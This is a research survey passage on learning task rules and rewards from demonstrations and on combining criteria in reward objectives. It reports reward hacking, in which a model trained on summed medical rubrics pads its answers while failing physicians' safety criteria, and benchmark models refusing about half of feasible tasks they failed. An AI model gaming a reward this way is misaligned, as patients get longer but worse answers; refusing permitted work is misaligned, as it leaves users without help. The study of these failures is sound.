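### Learning relations from demonstrations

Munzer, Piot and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains*, introduced the first IRL method for relational domains. They tested it in a simulated world of blocks, where a state is a list of facts such as on(X, Y) and clear(X), which means that nothing is on top of X. The method first trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator's actions, and treats its score q(s, a) as the long-run value of taking action a in state s. It then works backwards to the reward that would produce those values:

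r(s, a) = q(s, a) − γ max_b q(s′, b)

where s′ is the next state and b ranges over the actions available there. Finally, it fits a decision tree to these rewards. The tree asks questions such as "is any block on another block?", so it applies to any number of blocks.

In one task the demonstrator put every block on the floor. When all the demonstrations used four blocks, the method usually learned one of two rewards: a high value when four blocks were clear, or a high value when no block was on another. These agree with four blocks, but with five, the first also rewards a state where one block is still stacked. Munzer and colleagues point out that the demonstrations give no reason to prefer either. Training on a mix of four-block and five-block demonstrations solved the problem. With a simpler tree, rewards learned from the mix led to the right actions in more than 98% of sampled states with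 15 blocks. The relational vocabulary could express the right rule, but the learner needed varied demonstrations to pick it reliably.

#### Arrangements made by people

The blocks demonstrations came from a computed policy, but those in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025) came from 35 people, who arranged coloured objects in a box on a screen. Each participant first saw eight arrangements that satisfied 12 rules, such as "blue objects are north of red ones" or "every red object touches another red one". They then made eight of their own, following whatever patterns they had noticed. Afterwards they described the patterns in English, then learned a formal language for such rules and described the patterns again in formulas.

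The program searched for rules that held in all eight of a participant's arrangements. It then estimated how often randomly placed objects would satisfy each rule, and kept the rule only if the chance of its holding in all eight by accident was below 5%. The table gives the average share of participants for whom each kind of rule was recovered or stated:

| Kind of rule (three of each) | Inferred from arrangements | Stated in English | Written as a formula |
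| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction between colours | 100% | 94% | 83% |
| Touching the same colour | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| Fitting into a corner | 90% | 63% | 7% |
| Staying inside the box | 80% | 3% | 2% |

Almost nobody mentioned that the objects belonged in the box, probably because it seemed too obvious, but most people's arrangements showed it. Here, learning from examples dropped far fewer relational conditions than asking people to write them down.

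This was a favourable test because the program's language could express all 12 rules. The comparison counts the rules the program recovered but not any it added. Participants generally agreed that an arrangement generated from the inferred rules matched their own, but extra rules would tend to make it resemble theirs more.

Cuellar and colleagues also measured how a larger vocabulary affects the search for rules. The number of possible relations grows with the square of the number of object classes, and faster still when a rule can join relations with "or". Limiting the forms a rule could take cut the number of candidate rules from about 470,000 to 49,000 and the search time from 61 seconds to 4.5, without changing the inferred rules for any participant. The chance test would be less useful for a table where every object has a usual place. Random placement rarely puts objects in their usual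 places, so the test would treat relations that merely result from those places as intended.

#### Moving the object instead of the robot

A person who pulls a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from whatever is beside the laptop. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) instead had the person move the objects while the robot repeats the same motion, so any change in how acceptable the motion is must come from the objects.

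A study compared learners with different inputs. One learner received the robot's state and the objects' coordinates. A relational model received the hand's position relative to each object, along with the object's type. Two graph models inferred relations from a network of objects. In the test scene, a cup stood next to a laptop, and the robot needed to avoid only the laptop.

When the corrections changed the robot's motion, every model assigned a high cost to the area where the laptop and cup had originally stood, and none learned that the laptop was what mattered. When the corrections moved the laptop instead, the relational model learned a cost close to the true one. The graph models made the robot avoid too wide an area, and the model with plain coordinates still did not connect the cost with the laptop. In this experiment, a model needed both suitable inputs and varied scenes to learn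 the cost well. The experiment is small, though, and Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections themselves.

A learner given relational inputs can still learn an absolute rule. Ngui and colleagues warn that a graph model can use a large object, such as the table, as a stand-in for absolute position. If the table never moves, "60 cm from the table's centre" works as well as a fixed coordinate.

The choice of relations matters too. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) learns rewards from videos by representing each frame as a network of objects joined by their distances. Distances alone would not distinguish the left of a plate from the right, but the method also records each object's coordinates. With 25 demonstrations per task, robots trained on this reward succeeded more than 92% of the time on two short three-dimensional tasks, compared with less than 4% for GraphIRL, an earlier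 method that also uses pairwise geometry.

Both methods use relations, so the difference must come mostly from something else. One likely cause is that GORDON leaves the robot's body out of the network. Protopapa and colleagues measured how well the reward separated successful from failed traces on a shoe-packing task, using a ratio where 1 means no separation and lower is better. The ratio was 0.63 without the robot and 0.76 with it. When they added 1 cm of noise to the object positions, the ratio with the robot rose to 0.985, while the version without the robot still worked. The relations between a moving arm and everything else can obscure the few relations that define the task.

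### When the reference object moves

Most experiments that move objects after training test action-copying policies rather than learned rewards, but they still show which rules a set of demonstrations leaves open. In *Learning from 10 Demos*, Rana, Abou-Chakra and colleagues (2024) taught a robot the steps of making tea, using ten demonstrations per step. When they recorded its movements in fixed room coordinates, it succeeded 59.7% of the time in familiar layouts and never in new ones. When they recorded movements relative to the relevant part of the target object, such as a cup's handle, it succeeded 90.9% of the time in familiar layouts and 83.1% in new ones.

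In that study, a person chose the relevant part. *TReF-6* (2025) instead infers a coordinate frame from a single demonstration. One demonstration shows only one layout, so the choice of frame has to depend largely on assumptions built into the method.

LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, has 50 demonstrations of each task, but their layouts are nearly identical. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that policies with success rates above 90% on the standard tasks often reached for an object's usual place after the researchers moved the object, and sometimes after they removed it.

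In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) generated 132,610 demonstrations with the objects in different positions and gave the policy a list of those positions. When objects swapped places, the policy succeeded in 51% to 94% of trials in three of the four groups of tasks, where no earlier model had exceeded 20%. Random placement is less suitable for relational tasks, because moving the bowl makes "the bowl next to the plate" false. For these tasks, Singh and Kanjilal used only small displacements. Moving the bowl and plate together would keep the description true while varying their absolute positions.

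A policy can also fail on new combinations of objects and regions that it saw separately in training. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) reports that success dropped from 44% to 0% on such combinations.

The opposite mistake is to enforce a relation and drop the absolute condition that should go with it. "The cube is behind the bowl" doesn't specify which object should move. In *Same Goal, Different Words*, Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026) ran 864 simulated trials with three robot-control models. In one trial, the robot moved the bowl forward instead of moving the cube back, and the automatic check counted this as a success. A robot rewarded for having the fork left of the plate could likewise earn the reward by pushing the plate to the right, unless another condition required the plate to stay in place. Timing also matters. The robots reached the requested arrangement at some point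 in 43.2% of trials, but it was still in place at the end in only 21.8%.

### Recognizing a relation in an image

So far the learner has mostly received object positions as numbers. A reward that works from camera images must first recognize the relation between the objects. Reward models for generated images need the same ability when a prompt specifies where objects should be.

Anupam, Lal and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReason*, tested this with vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. They took 300 cluttered scenes for each task from recordings of real robots, and a person checked the correct answers. The models had to list the objects from left to right, or from nearest to farthest, and an answer counted only if the whole order was right. These are the best scores of four models on unmarked images:

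| Objects | Chance | Left to right | Nearest to farthest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 60.0% | 35.7% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 38.4% | 18.3% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 22.3% | 6.0% |

All four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Some scenes were also harder than a fork beside a plate, with objects that overlapped or were at nearly the same distance.

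Even a model with 80% accuracy on two objects would provide a weak reward. Suppose the reward is 1 if the model classifies the fork as left of the plate and 0 otherwise, and its errors on different images are independent. In a minimal pair, the correct arrangement scores higher only if the model classifies both images correctly, which happens 64% of the time. At 71.3% accuracy, this falls to 51%. In most of the remaining pairs, both images get the same reward, which counts as a failure.

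Part of the difficulty is finding the objects. When Anupam and colleagues drew boxes around them, Gemini's score for ordering five objects from left to right rose from 18% to 31% at a medium reasoning setting. But GPT-5 did worse with the boxes when ordering three objects from left to right.

Wording can also cause mistakes. Asking for the mustard to be right of the raisin box means the same as asking for the box to be left of the mustard, as long as the mustard is the object to move. Across all their tasks, Abbas and colleagues found that describing the relation from the reference object's side lowered success by 12.2 percentage points. In text-only tests, one model's language component made six errors on instructions worded this way, reversing the relation each time.

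Training can remove some of the weakness in recognizing relations. Anupam and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on 700 automatically labelled examples of each task. Its accuracy with three objects rose from about chance to 66% for depth and 68% for left to right, better than any of the four larger models. A person who checked a sample of five-object scenes found that the automatic labels gave the wrong order in 27% of the depth examples and 16% of the left-to-right ones.

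## Requirements joined by "and" in objectives that add up scores

Even if an objective correctly scores the plate order, the fork's place and the hand's path separately, it may not require the robot to get all three right. Whether it does depends on how it combines the scores. If each condition has a score c between 0 and 1, the common choices are a weighted sum, w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃, a product, c₁c₂c₃, and a minimum, min(c₁, c₂, c₃).

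| Scores | Sum, equal weights | Product | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

If every score is 0 or 1, the product and the minimum both act as a logical "and". With partial scores, the product falls with every imperfect score, while the minimum depends only on the lowest one. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the minimum to score how well a language model follows a list of instructions, because an answer that meets most of them but completely violates one is still a failure.

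All three methods give their top score to a trace that meets every condition, so the choice of method matters only when meeting them all is difficult or impossible.

### An expensive third condition

Suppose each of the three table rules is worth 1 point, and the robot loses 0.1 points for every extra second. Following the plate order takes one extra second, placing the fork correctly takes two, and moving the hand around the centrepiece takes twelve. We multiply the minimum by 3 so that a fully correct job is worth 3 points under both methods.

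| Rules the robot follows | Time cost | Sum | Minimum × 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plates and fork | 0.3 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| All three | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A robot that maximizes the sum of the scores reaches across the centrepiece, because going around it loses 1.2 points and gains only 1. Maximizing the minimum score instead makes the robot go around. The sum still ranks every minimal pair correctly, so this is another case where the objective includes the condition but other terms outweigh it.

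Using the minimum also has a weakness. If going around the centrepiece took 30 seconds, the robot would lose 3.3 points and gain 3 by following all three rules, so it would score highest by ignoring them all. A robot maximizing the sum would still follow the rules for the plates and fork.

Adding and multiplying scores also encourage different improvements while an agent is still learning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) analyzes conditions that an agent meets independently, each with some probability. Making a condition more likely raises the expected score at a rate equal to the condition's weight under a sum, but under a product the rate equals the probability that all the other conditions hold. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the product's rate is 0.81 for the third condition and 0.18 for each of the others, whereas an equally weighted sum has a rate of 0.33 for all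 three. But if all three probabilities are 0.1, the product's rate is only 0.01 for each condition, which leaves the agent very little to learn from.

### Making the weights large enough

One possible fix is to raise the weight. If the centrepiece rule were worth 1.3 points instead of 1, following all three rules would earn 1.8 points, while skipping the centrepiece rule would still earn 1.7. In general, a sum enforces an "and" if each condition's weight exceeds the most an agent could gain by breaking it.

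A similar result holds when outcomes are uncertain. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) considers an agent that must keep some cost below a limit c, and that receives a penalty of λ times the cost whenever a trace reaches the limit. Let G be the difference between the most reward the agent can expect if it ignores the limit and the most it can expect if it never reaches it. Because the agent can always choose to stay below the limit, an optimal agent's expected penalty is at most G. Each breach brings a penalty of at least λc, so the chance of a breach is at most G/(λc). If G is 10, c is 5 and the designer will tolerate a 1% chance of a breach, setting λ to 200 is enough.

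This works if the designer knows G, but G depends on the environment and on how capable the agent is. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) reports that agents that could earn a lot of reward needed larger penalties to stay within the constraint, but the same penalties often led to very poor behaviour elsewhere. The reward an agent can earn also rises during training. A penalty suited to the end of training may therefore be so large at the start that the agent learns only to satisfy the constraint.

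The usable range of penalty weights can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a simulated four-legged robot trained with a penalty weight of 1 maximized its reward but violated the constraint by a wide margin. With a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

*CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties, such as squared ones, typically need an infinite weight to match a strict constraint. Suppose the robot gains g points for each centimetre its hand cuts into the forbidden zone and loses ρ times the square of that distance. Its score is highest when the hand cuts in by g/(2ρ) centimetres, which shrinks as ρ grows but never reaches zero.

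*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) finds that when a reward adds up a language model's scores on several criteria, equally weighted criteria can contribute unequal amounts. For example, a judge might raise the formatting score from 0.1 to 0.9 when an answer becomes well formatted, but raise the safety score only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it becomes safe. If each score has a weight of one half, the formatting improvement adds 0.4 to the reward and the safety improvement adds 0.1.

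#### A task that no weights can enforce

In some tasks every choice of weights fails. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, A and B, and as much of the remaining time as possible at a base. From the base it has to move to A or B. From either region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability meets both requirements.

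Give the robot 1 point for each step at the base, a points for each step in A and b points for each step in B:

- If a is greater than b, the robot never gains by visiting B, and the reverse holds if b is greater.
- If a and b are equal and above 1, it does best to stay in one region forever.
- If they are equal and below 1, it does best to return to the base every other step. That leaves half its time for A and B together, when they need two thirds.
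- If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same, including policies that neglect B.

As a remedy, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to keep changing the weights while the robot operates. A region's weight rises when the robot has spent too little time there and falls when it has spent more than enough. The robot also observes the current weights, so it can determine which requirement is behind. Like the wet bit, the weights add memory to the state.

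### The lava gridworld

A designer who writes a reward by hand can at least try a larger weight. A learned reward gets its weights from the data, and an example from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues shows how that can go wrong. They removed the water and drying tiles from the grid with the recharging robot, leaving two requirements: reach a recharging tile, and never touch lava.

A reward was learned by maximum entropy IRL, which also matches feature totals and assumes that a demonstrator's probability of taking a route grows exponentially with the route's reward. The features were whether the robot was on lava, whether it was on a recharging tile, and whether it was wet. With a discount factor of 0.69, a robot maximizing the learned reward avoided the lava and reached a recharging tile.

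Then they removed the charging tile at the top left and kept the reward and discount factor the same. A safe route to another charger remained, but the route with the highest total now went through lava.

In an example with invented numbers, the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends on the charger and a penalty of 1.5 for touching lava. With a discount factor of 0.69 per step, reaching a charger after n steps and staying there is worth 0.69ⁿ/0.31.

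| Route | Total reward | Available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe, 4 steps to the nearest charger | 0.73 | Before the change only |
| Through lava at step 2, 3 steps to a charger | 1.06 − 0.71 = 0.35 | Before and after |
| Safe, 8 steps to another charger | 0.17 | Before and after |

Any lava penalty between 0.69 and 1.88 produces the same reversal. A penalty above 2.23 would keep the robot off the lava on every map, because at this discount factor all the charging it could do afterwards is worth at most 0.69/0.31, or 2.23. A large enough penalty would therefore have solved this version of the problem, but demonstrations on one map don't provide much reason to learn it. Maximum entropy IRL increases the penalty only while its model predicts more lava visits than the demonstrations contain, and that gap is small once the penalty makes lava routes unlikely on the first map. The threshold of 2.23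 also depends on the discount factor, and would rise to 99 at a discount factor of 0.99.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues contrast this with the specification "never on lava, and at some point on a charger". This specification gives 0 to any trace that touches lava, on either map, however soon the robot recharges. They could also add the drying rule without choosing a weight for it. Their program searched 930 candidate rules, found the right one from five demonstrations in about 95 seconds, and joined it to the others with "and".

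The comparison favours the specification, though, because the robot already had the lava rule in its program, whereas the IRL method had to learn it from demonstrations. The example shows that a learned sum can be fragile, but not that the other method would have inferred the lava rule. If someone removed all the chargers, every trace would score 0 under the specification, so it would give the robot no reason to avoid lava.

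### Medical answers scored by checklist

Developers now often train language models on sums of this kind, using rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for a good answer. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the results. Because the criteria are written out rather than inferred, researchers can study the effect of combining conditions separately from the problem of learning them.

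*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions using an objective that adds up scores for separate criteria. It then measured coverage, the score on the kind of checklist used in training, and appropriateness, the score on separate criteria written by physicians. One of the physicians' criteria is whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. The paper proposes a method called ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all its criteria. Each group also has a clause that cancels the credit for a serious failure, such as delaying urgent care.

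| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The ProRubric model wrote about half as much and met both.

Grouping the original criteria, without rewording them or adding the failure clauses, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Neither changing the weights nor shortening the answers by 42% fixed the problem. So how the scores are combined matters, but it doesn't explain the whole loss. Having the judge give one overall score for the entire list recovered nearly 40%, slightly more than grouping did. This suggests that much of the harm comes from rewarding each criterion separately, and that a strict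 "and" is only one way to avoid that.

A test on the untrained model's answers supports the same conclusion. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points when the criteria were summed, but lowered it by 0.3 when they were grouped. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points with summing and 0.8 with grouping. Grouping removed the reward for padding but did not increase the penalty for the omission. ProRubric raised that penalty to 2.2 points.

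Other methods combine sums with stricter rules. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to use tools safely, gives critical actions larger weights and adds a penalty when an agent breaks a strict rule. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. The remaining criteria count only if the answer passes this check.

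### When language models must follow every instruction

Tests with many conditions show how much an average can hide. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) introduced Constraint Saturation Evaluation, a test in which a model must write a short text that meets between 1 and 12 constraints at once. Programs check the constraints, which are of 36 types, such as an exact number of sentences, a forbidden letter or sentences in alphabetical order. Vasileva ran 369,753 checks on 15 models.

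With k constraints, the average pass rate for a single constraint closely follows

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each added constraint reduces the pass rate for individual constraints by about 8% of its previous value. The share of responses that pass every constraint falls much faster. With eight constraints, about 41% of individual constraints pass, but only 5.7% of responses pass all eight. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Newer models may do better.

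#### Why 5.7% is higher than it should be

If responses met each of the eight constraints independently with probability 0.41, 0.08% of them (0.41⁸) would meet all eight. The observed rate is about 70 times higher.

Differences between models explain part of this. At k = 8, GPT-5.5 passed 80.2% of individual constraints, while DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 12.1%. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and averaging the results gives 1.5%, three quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5.

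Some constraints are much easier than others, but this variation doesn't raise the joint pass rate, because a response has to pass the hard ones it receives too. When constraints are chosen at random, the effects of easy and hard ones cancel out on average, or slightly lower the joint pass rate because no constraint appears twice. Vasileva's selection was not fully random because she excluded impossible combinations, but she found no significant change in average difficulty as k increased.

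The rest must come mostly from failures that occur together. Vasileva describes failures within a response as nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of constraints. Even a correlation this small adds up over eight constraints:

| Assumption | Responses passing all eight |
| --- | --- |
| Independent, same rate for every model | 0.08% |
| Independent, each model's own rate | 1.5% |
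| Same, with a correlation of 0.067 between all pairs | about 2.7% |
| Observed | 5.7% |

The third row uses a beta-binomial model, a standard way to represent equally correlated outcomes. The remaining gap probably reflects failures that affect a whole response, since failures that cluster in some responses leave more of the others fully correct. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the feasible tasks they failed, and a refusal can fail most constraints at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer between the required tags only 47% of the time, and when it didn't, the checkers also scored its working notes.

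#### Which constraints fail first

Structural constraints, such as exact word or paragraph counts, lost about 7.3% of their single-constraint pass rate for each constraint added. Lexical constraints, such as including or avoiding a word, lost 3.6%. The four ordering constraints lost between 6.0% and 6.7%, and the four that Vasileva classes as relational lost between 3.1% and 6.3%. These categories only partly match the ones in this report. For example, the ordering constraints concern the length or first words of sentences, not the order of events.

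*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between individual and joint success in conversations where users add constraints over several turns and the final answer must meet all of them. Xu and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,245 tasks with constraints that a program can check. On average, models met every constraint in 33.4% of one-constraint tasks, 20.5% of two-constraint tasks and 12.5% of three-constraint tasks. The pass rate for individual constraints stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%. It may not have fallen because the researchers kept only tasks that a strong model had solved within eight attempts, which would remove many of the hardest combinations.

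On a second set of tasks, language-model judges checked requirements such as tone or persona. Models met 90.6% of the individual requirements. On the 24 tasks with 15 to 20 requirements, they met about 84% of individual requirements but met every requirement only 28.3% of the time. If failures at that average rate were independent, models would have met every requirement about 6% of the time, so here too failures tended to occur together.

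#### What this means for scoring by averages

Both benchmarks test whether models follow stated instructions. The checkers include all of these instructions, so a failure does not show that a learned objective lacks the condition. Such a failure is closer to that of the agent that visited coloured spheres in the wrong order even though its reward penalized this. The benchmarks do not test whether a reward model would detect the broken instruction.

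A model's average score can be high even if it rarely meets every constraint at once, and the two measures can rank models differently. Across all of Vasileva's feasible tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet met 49.4% of individual constraints and GPT-5.4 Pro met 35.6%. But GPT-5.4 Pro met every constraint in 23.2% of its responses, compared with 17.3% for Claude. A reward based on the average would therefore be higher for the model that completes fewer tasks. It would even score a model that always meets seven of eight constraints, and so never succeeds, above one that meets all eight in 80% of its responses and none in the rest.

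Partial credit within a constraint widens the gap between the score and full compliance. When asked not to repeat any word, models averaged 78.6% on a graded score but fully complied only 28.4% of the time.

An average is still easier to learn from than a product. Many training methods generate several answers to the same prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If 5.7% of answers met all eight constraints and the reward were the product of the eight scores, about 63% of groups of eight answers would contain only zeros and give the model nothing to learn from. The true share would probably be higher, because Vasileva found that models tend to repeat the same failure when they retry a prompt. An average would distinguish an answer that meets six constraints from one that meets two. ProRubric's small groups of requirements are a compromise between an average and a product,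 but since it adds up the groups' scores, a model can still make up for failing one group by passing another.

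## What examples of correct behaviour can and cannot establish

Even a learner that can express every condition a person cares about, and require all of them to hold, has to work out which conditions the person intended. Usually it has only examples of correct behaviour. Few people record the wrong way to do a task such as laying a table. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) point out that producing a wrong example in medicine or driving could injure a patient or pedestrian.

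A correct example refutes a rule only if it violates that rule. For instance, a correct recording in which the spoon goes down first refutes the rule "the fork goes down before the spoon". A rule that accepts every recording can't be refuted this way. In linear temporal logic (LTL), that rule is written "true", so a learner that looks for the simplest rule that fits the correct examples will choose it and drop every condition.

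This also happens to neural networks. Shah and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to judge whether simulated air-combat missions had met their objectives. When they trained it only on successful missions, it classified every mission as a success.

### Gold's theorem

Roy and colleagues trace the difficulty to a theorem that E. Mark Gold proved in 1967. Gold's learner receives an endless list of correct examples, in any order and possibly with repeats, that eventually includes every correct one. After each example it guesses a rule, and it succeeds if its guesses eventually settle permanently on the right rule. Gold showed that if the possible rules include one for every finite set of examples and at least one for an infinite set, no learner succeeds on all of them.

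For any learner that can identify finite sets, the proof constructs a list of examples from which that learner fails to identify an infinite set. The list repeats the set's first example until the learner names the rule "only this one", as it eventually must. The list then adds the second example and repeats both until the learner names "only these two", and so on. The full list includes every member of the infinite set, but the learner never settles on an answer.

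Finite automata, which are like the reward machine for the plates but output only yes or no, meet Gold's condition. So do LTL formulas over finite traces, but many household tasks do not. The theorem doesn't apply if the learner also receives wrong examples labelled as wrong, or if it chooses from a finite pool of rules, such as the 930 candidates that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues searched to find the drying rule.

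With a finite pool of candidate rules, the learner can always pick the strictest one that still fits the examples. The examples eventually eliminate every rule that forbids something correct, and the right rule is the strictest one left. But this works only if the list includes every correct example. If everyone who lays the table happens to put the fork down before the spoon, the learner will keep treating that order as required.

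### Short rules and strict rules

A preference for short rules, such as the preference for small reward machines, tends to drop conditions, while a preference for strict rules tends to add them. The strictest rule that fits the recordings accepts only the traces in them. For the table, ten recordings would give a rule that accepts at most ten orders, although the true rule about the plates and bowl allows 6,720.

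Roy and colleagues combine the two preferences, extending to LTL a method that Avellaneda and Petrenko developed for finite automata. The designer sets a maximum formula size. The program then looks for a formula within that size that accepts every example and is as strict as possible, meaning that no other candidate accepts a strict subset of its traces. The size limit prevents the formula from listing the examples, and the preference for strictness rules out "true" whenever a stricter formula fits.

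A formula's size is the number of distinct parts it has. The formula (¬small) U large has four: "small", "¬small", "large" and the whole. In the same notation, the order of both plates and the bowl takes eight parts, and adding "fork before spoon" brings the total to 13. With a limit of four, the learner can include only one ordering rule and has to drop the other, while a limit of 13 lets it include an accidental rule as well, which a strict learner will do.

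To test the method, Roy and colleagues generated 10,000 ten-step traces from each of 12 common LTL patterns and set the maximum formula size to ten. The better of their two algorithms found a formula at least as strict as the true one for five patterns. For the other seven, its formula accepted some trace that the true one rejects, so the algorithm dropped conditions even though it favours stricter formulas.

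The set-up was part of the cause. At least two of the true formulas, as written, have more than ten parts. To save time, the algorithm also compared formulas only on traces of up to eight steps. The five successes may include formulas that were too strict, because Roy and colleagues do not report exact matches separately.

They also applied the method to simulated drone flights, which they had first grouped by similarity. It learned one formula in which the drone either always glides or never does, and another in which a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll. The first may result from the grouping, and the second probably reflects how aircraft turn. Both describe the flights correctly, but neither is necessarily something anyone wants from a drone.

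#### Allowing only the steps that someone has shown

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) uses a stricter learner. It identifies sub-goals from object positions that recur in the demonstrations, and builds an automaton whose state is the set of sub-goals completed so far. The automaton allows a step only if some demonstration includes that step from that state. It can still combine steps from different demonstrations into orders that appear in none of them.

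For a task with two stacks of two blocks, nine demonstrations produced an automaton that allowed six orders, which are all the orders that place each stack's lower block before its upper one. When the robot couldn't find the yellow block, it switched to another of these orders. With a spurious ordering rule, it might have had to wait, so such a rule can be a problem even if it never causes an incorrect result.

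This approach needs many demonstrations if a task has many independent parts. Suppose the eight pieces could be placed on the table in any order. Before the fourth step, there are 56 possible sets of three pieces on the table, each with five choices for the next piece, which makes 280 different fourth steps. Each demonstration shows one of them, so the learner needs at least 280 demonstrations before it allows every order. If people chose their orders at random, covering the fourth step alone would take about 1,740 demonstrations on average.

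Baert and colleagues report that the method of Roy and colleagues failed to infer correct specifications even for simple tasks of this kind.

### The size principle

In Gold's setting, the list can come in any order, so how often an example appears tells the learner nothing. A learner can get more out of demonstrations by making an assumption about how the demonstrator chose them. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator is equally likely to produce any acceptable trace. If a rule h accepts |h| traces, each then has probability 1/|h|, and for n independent demonstrations

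P(demonstrations | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ if they all satisfy h, and 0 otherwise.

A rule that allows fewer traces gives each one a higher probability. This is the size principle, which Shah and colleagues take from Joshua Tenenbaum's work on how people learn concepts.

"Large plate before small plate" accepts half as many orders as "anything goes", so each demonstration that puts the large plate first is twice as probable under the ordering rule. Ten such demonstrations are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable. A learner that initially rated the ordering rule 100 times less likely than "anything goes" would now favour the ordering rule by about ten to one. The demonstrations still don't contradict "anything goes", but they would be very unlikely under it.

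#### Rules that random behaviour would seldom satisfy

Counting traces treats them all as equally easy to produce, which they often aren't. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues instead ask how often an agent that acted at random would satisfy the rule. If p is the share of demonstrations that satisfy it and q is the share of random traces that do, the weight of the rule after n demonstrations is proportional to

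exp(n · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))])

provided that p is at least q, and is 0 otherwise. The quantity in square brackets is the information gain, which measures how far the demonstrator's success rate differs from the random one. When every demonstration satisfies the rule, the weight reduces to 1/qⁿ. Random behaviour always satisfies "anything goes", so that rule has a weight of 1, the lowest possible unless a rule is excluded altogether.

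The table shows how many demonstrations a rule needs to become 100 times as probable as "anything goes", if the two start out equally likely and every demonstration satisfies the rule:

| How often random behaviour satisfies the rule | Demonstrations needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 2 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 95% | 90 |
| 99% | 459 |

If people would otherwise place two pieces in random order, they would follow a rule about which goes first 50% of the time by chance. They might follow a ban on touching a small, seldom-reached patch of table 99% of the time without knowing about it. By this measure, some conditions on a single state are much harder to learn than an ordering condition.

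Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that if the same demonstrations satisfy two rules, and one rule accepts only some of the traces that the other accepts, the stricter rule never has the lower weight. Their method therefore favours strict rules, and the fixed pool of candidates limits how large a rule can be. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues drop the fixed pool and look for an automaton that minimizes the sum of its description length and how surprising the demonstrations would be if it were the true rule.

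A learner that prefers stricter rules can also drop a relational condition. Suppose the table has 100 possible spots for the fork, and in every demonstration both the plate and the fork are in their usual places. A randomly placed fork would satisfy "the fork is on this spot" 1% of the time and "the fork is left of the plate" about 50% of the time. Each demonstration therefore favours the first rule by a factor of 50, and three favour it by 125,000 to one, so the learner adopts a spurious condition on absolute position in place of the relational one.

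### Orders that hold by accident

Like left–right positions, the order in which two pieces are placed can stay the same across demonstrations by chance and look like a rule. If people place the eight pieces in random order, an average of 7 of the 28 pairs are placed in the same order in all three of three demonstrations, and about 0.05 in all ten of ten.

A true ordering rule makes accidental ordering patterns more common. Suppose the large plate, small plate and bowl must go down in that order, and people choose at random among the orders that follow this rule. The large plate then precedes the fork three quarters of the time, because it must go down before two other pieces. The bowl tends to come late because two pieces must go down before it.

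| Demonstrations | Accidental orders if no order matters (28 pairs) | Accidental orders if the plates and bowl have a fixed order (25 other pairs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 0.03 |

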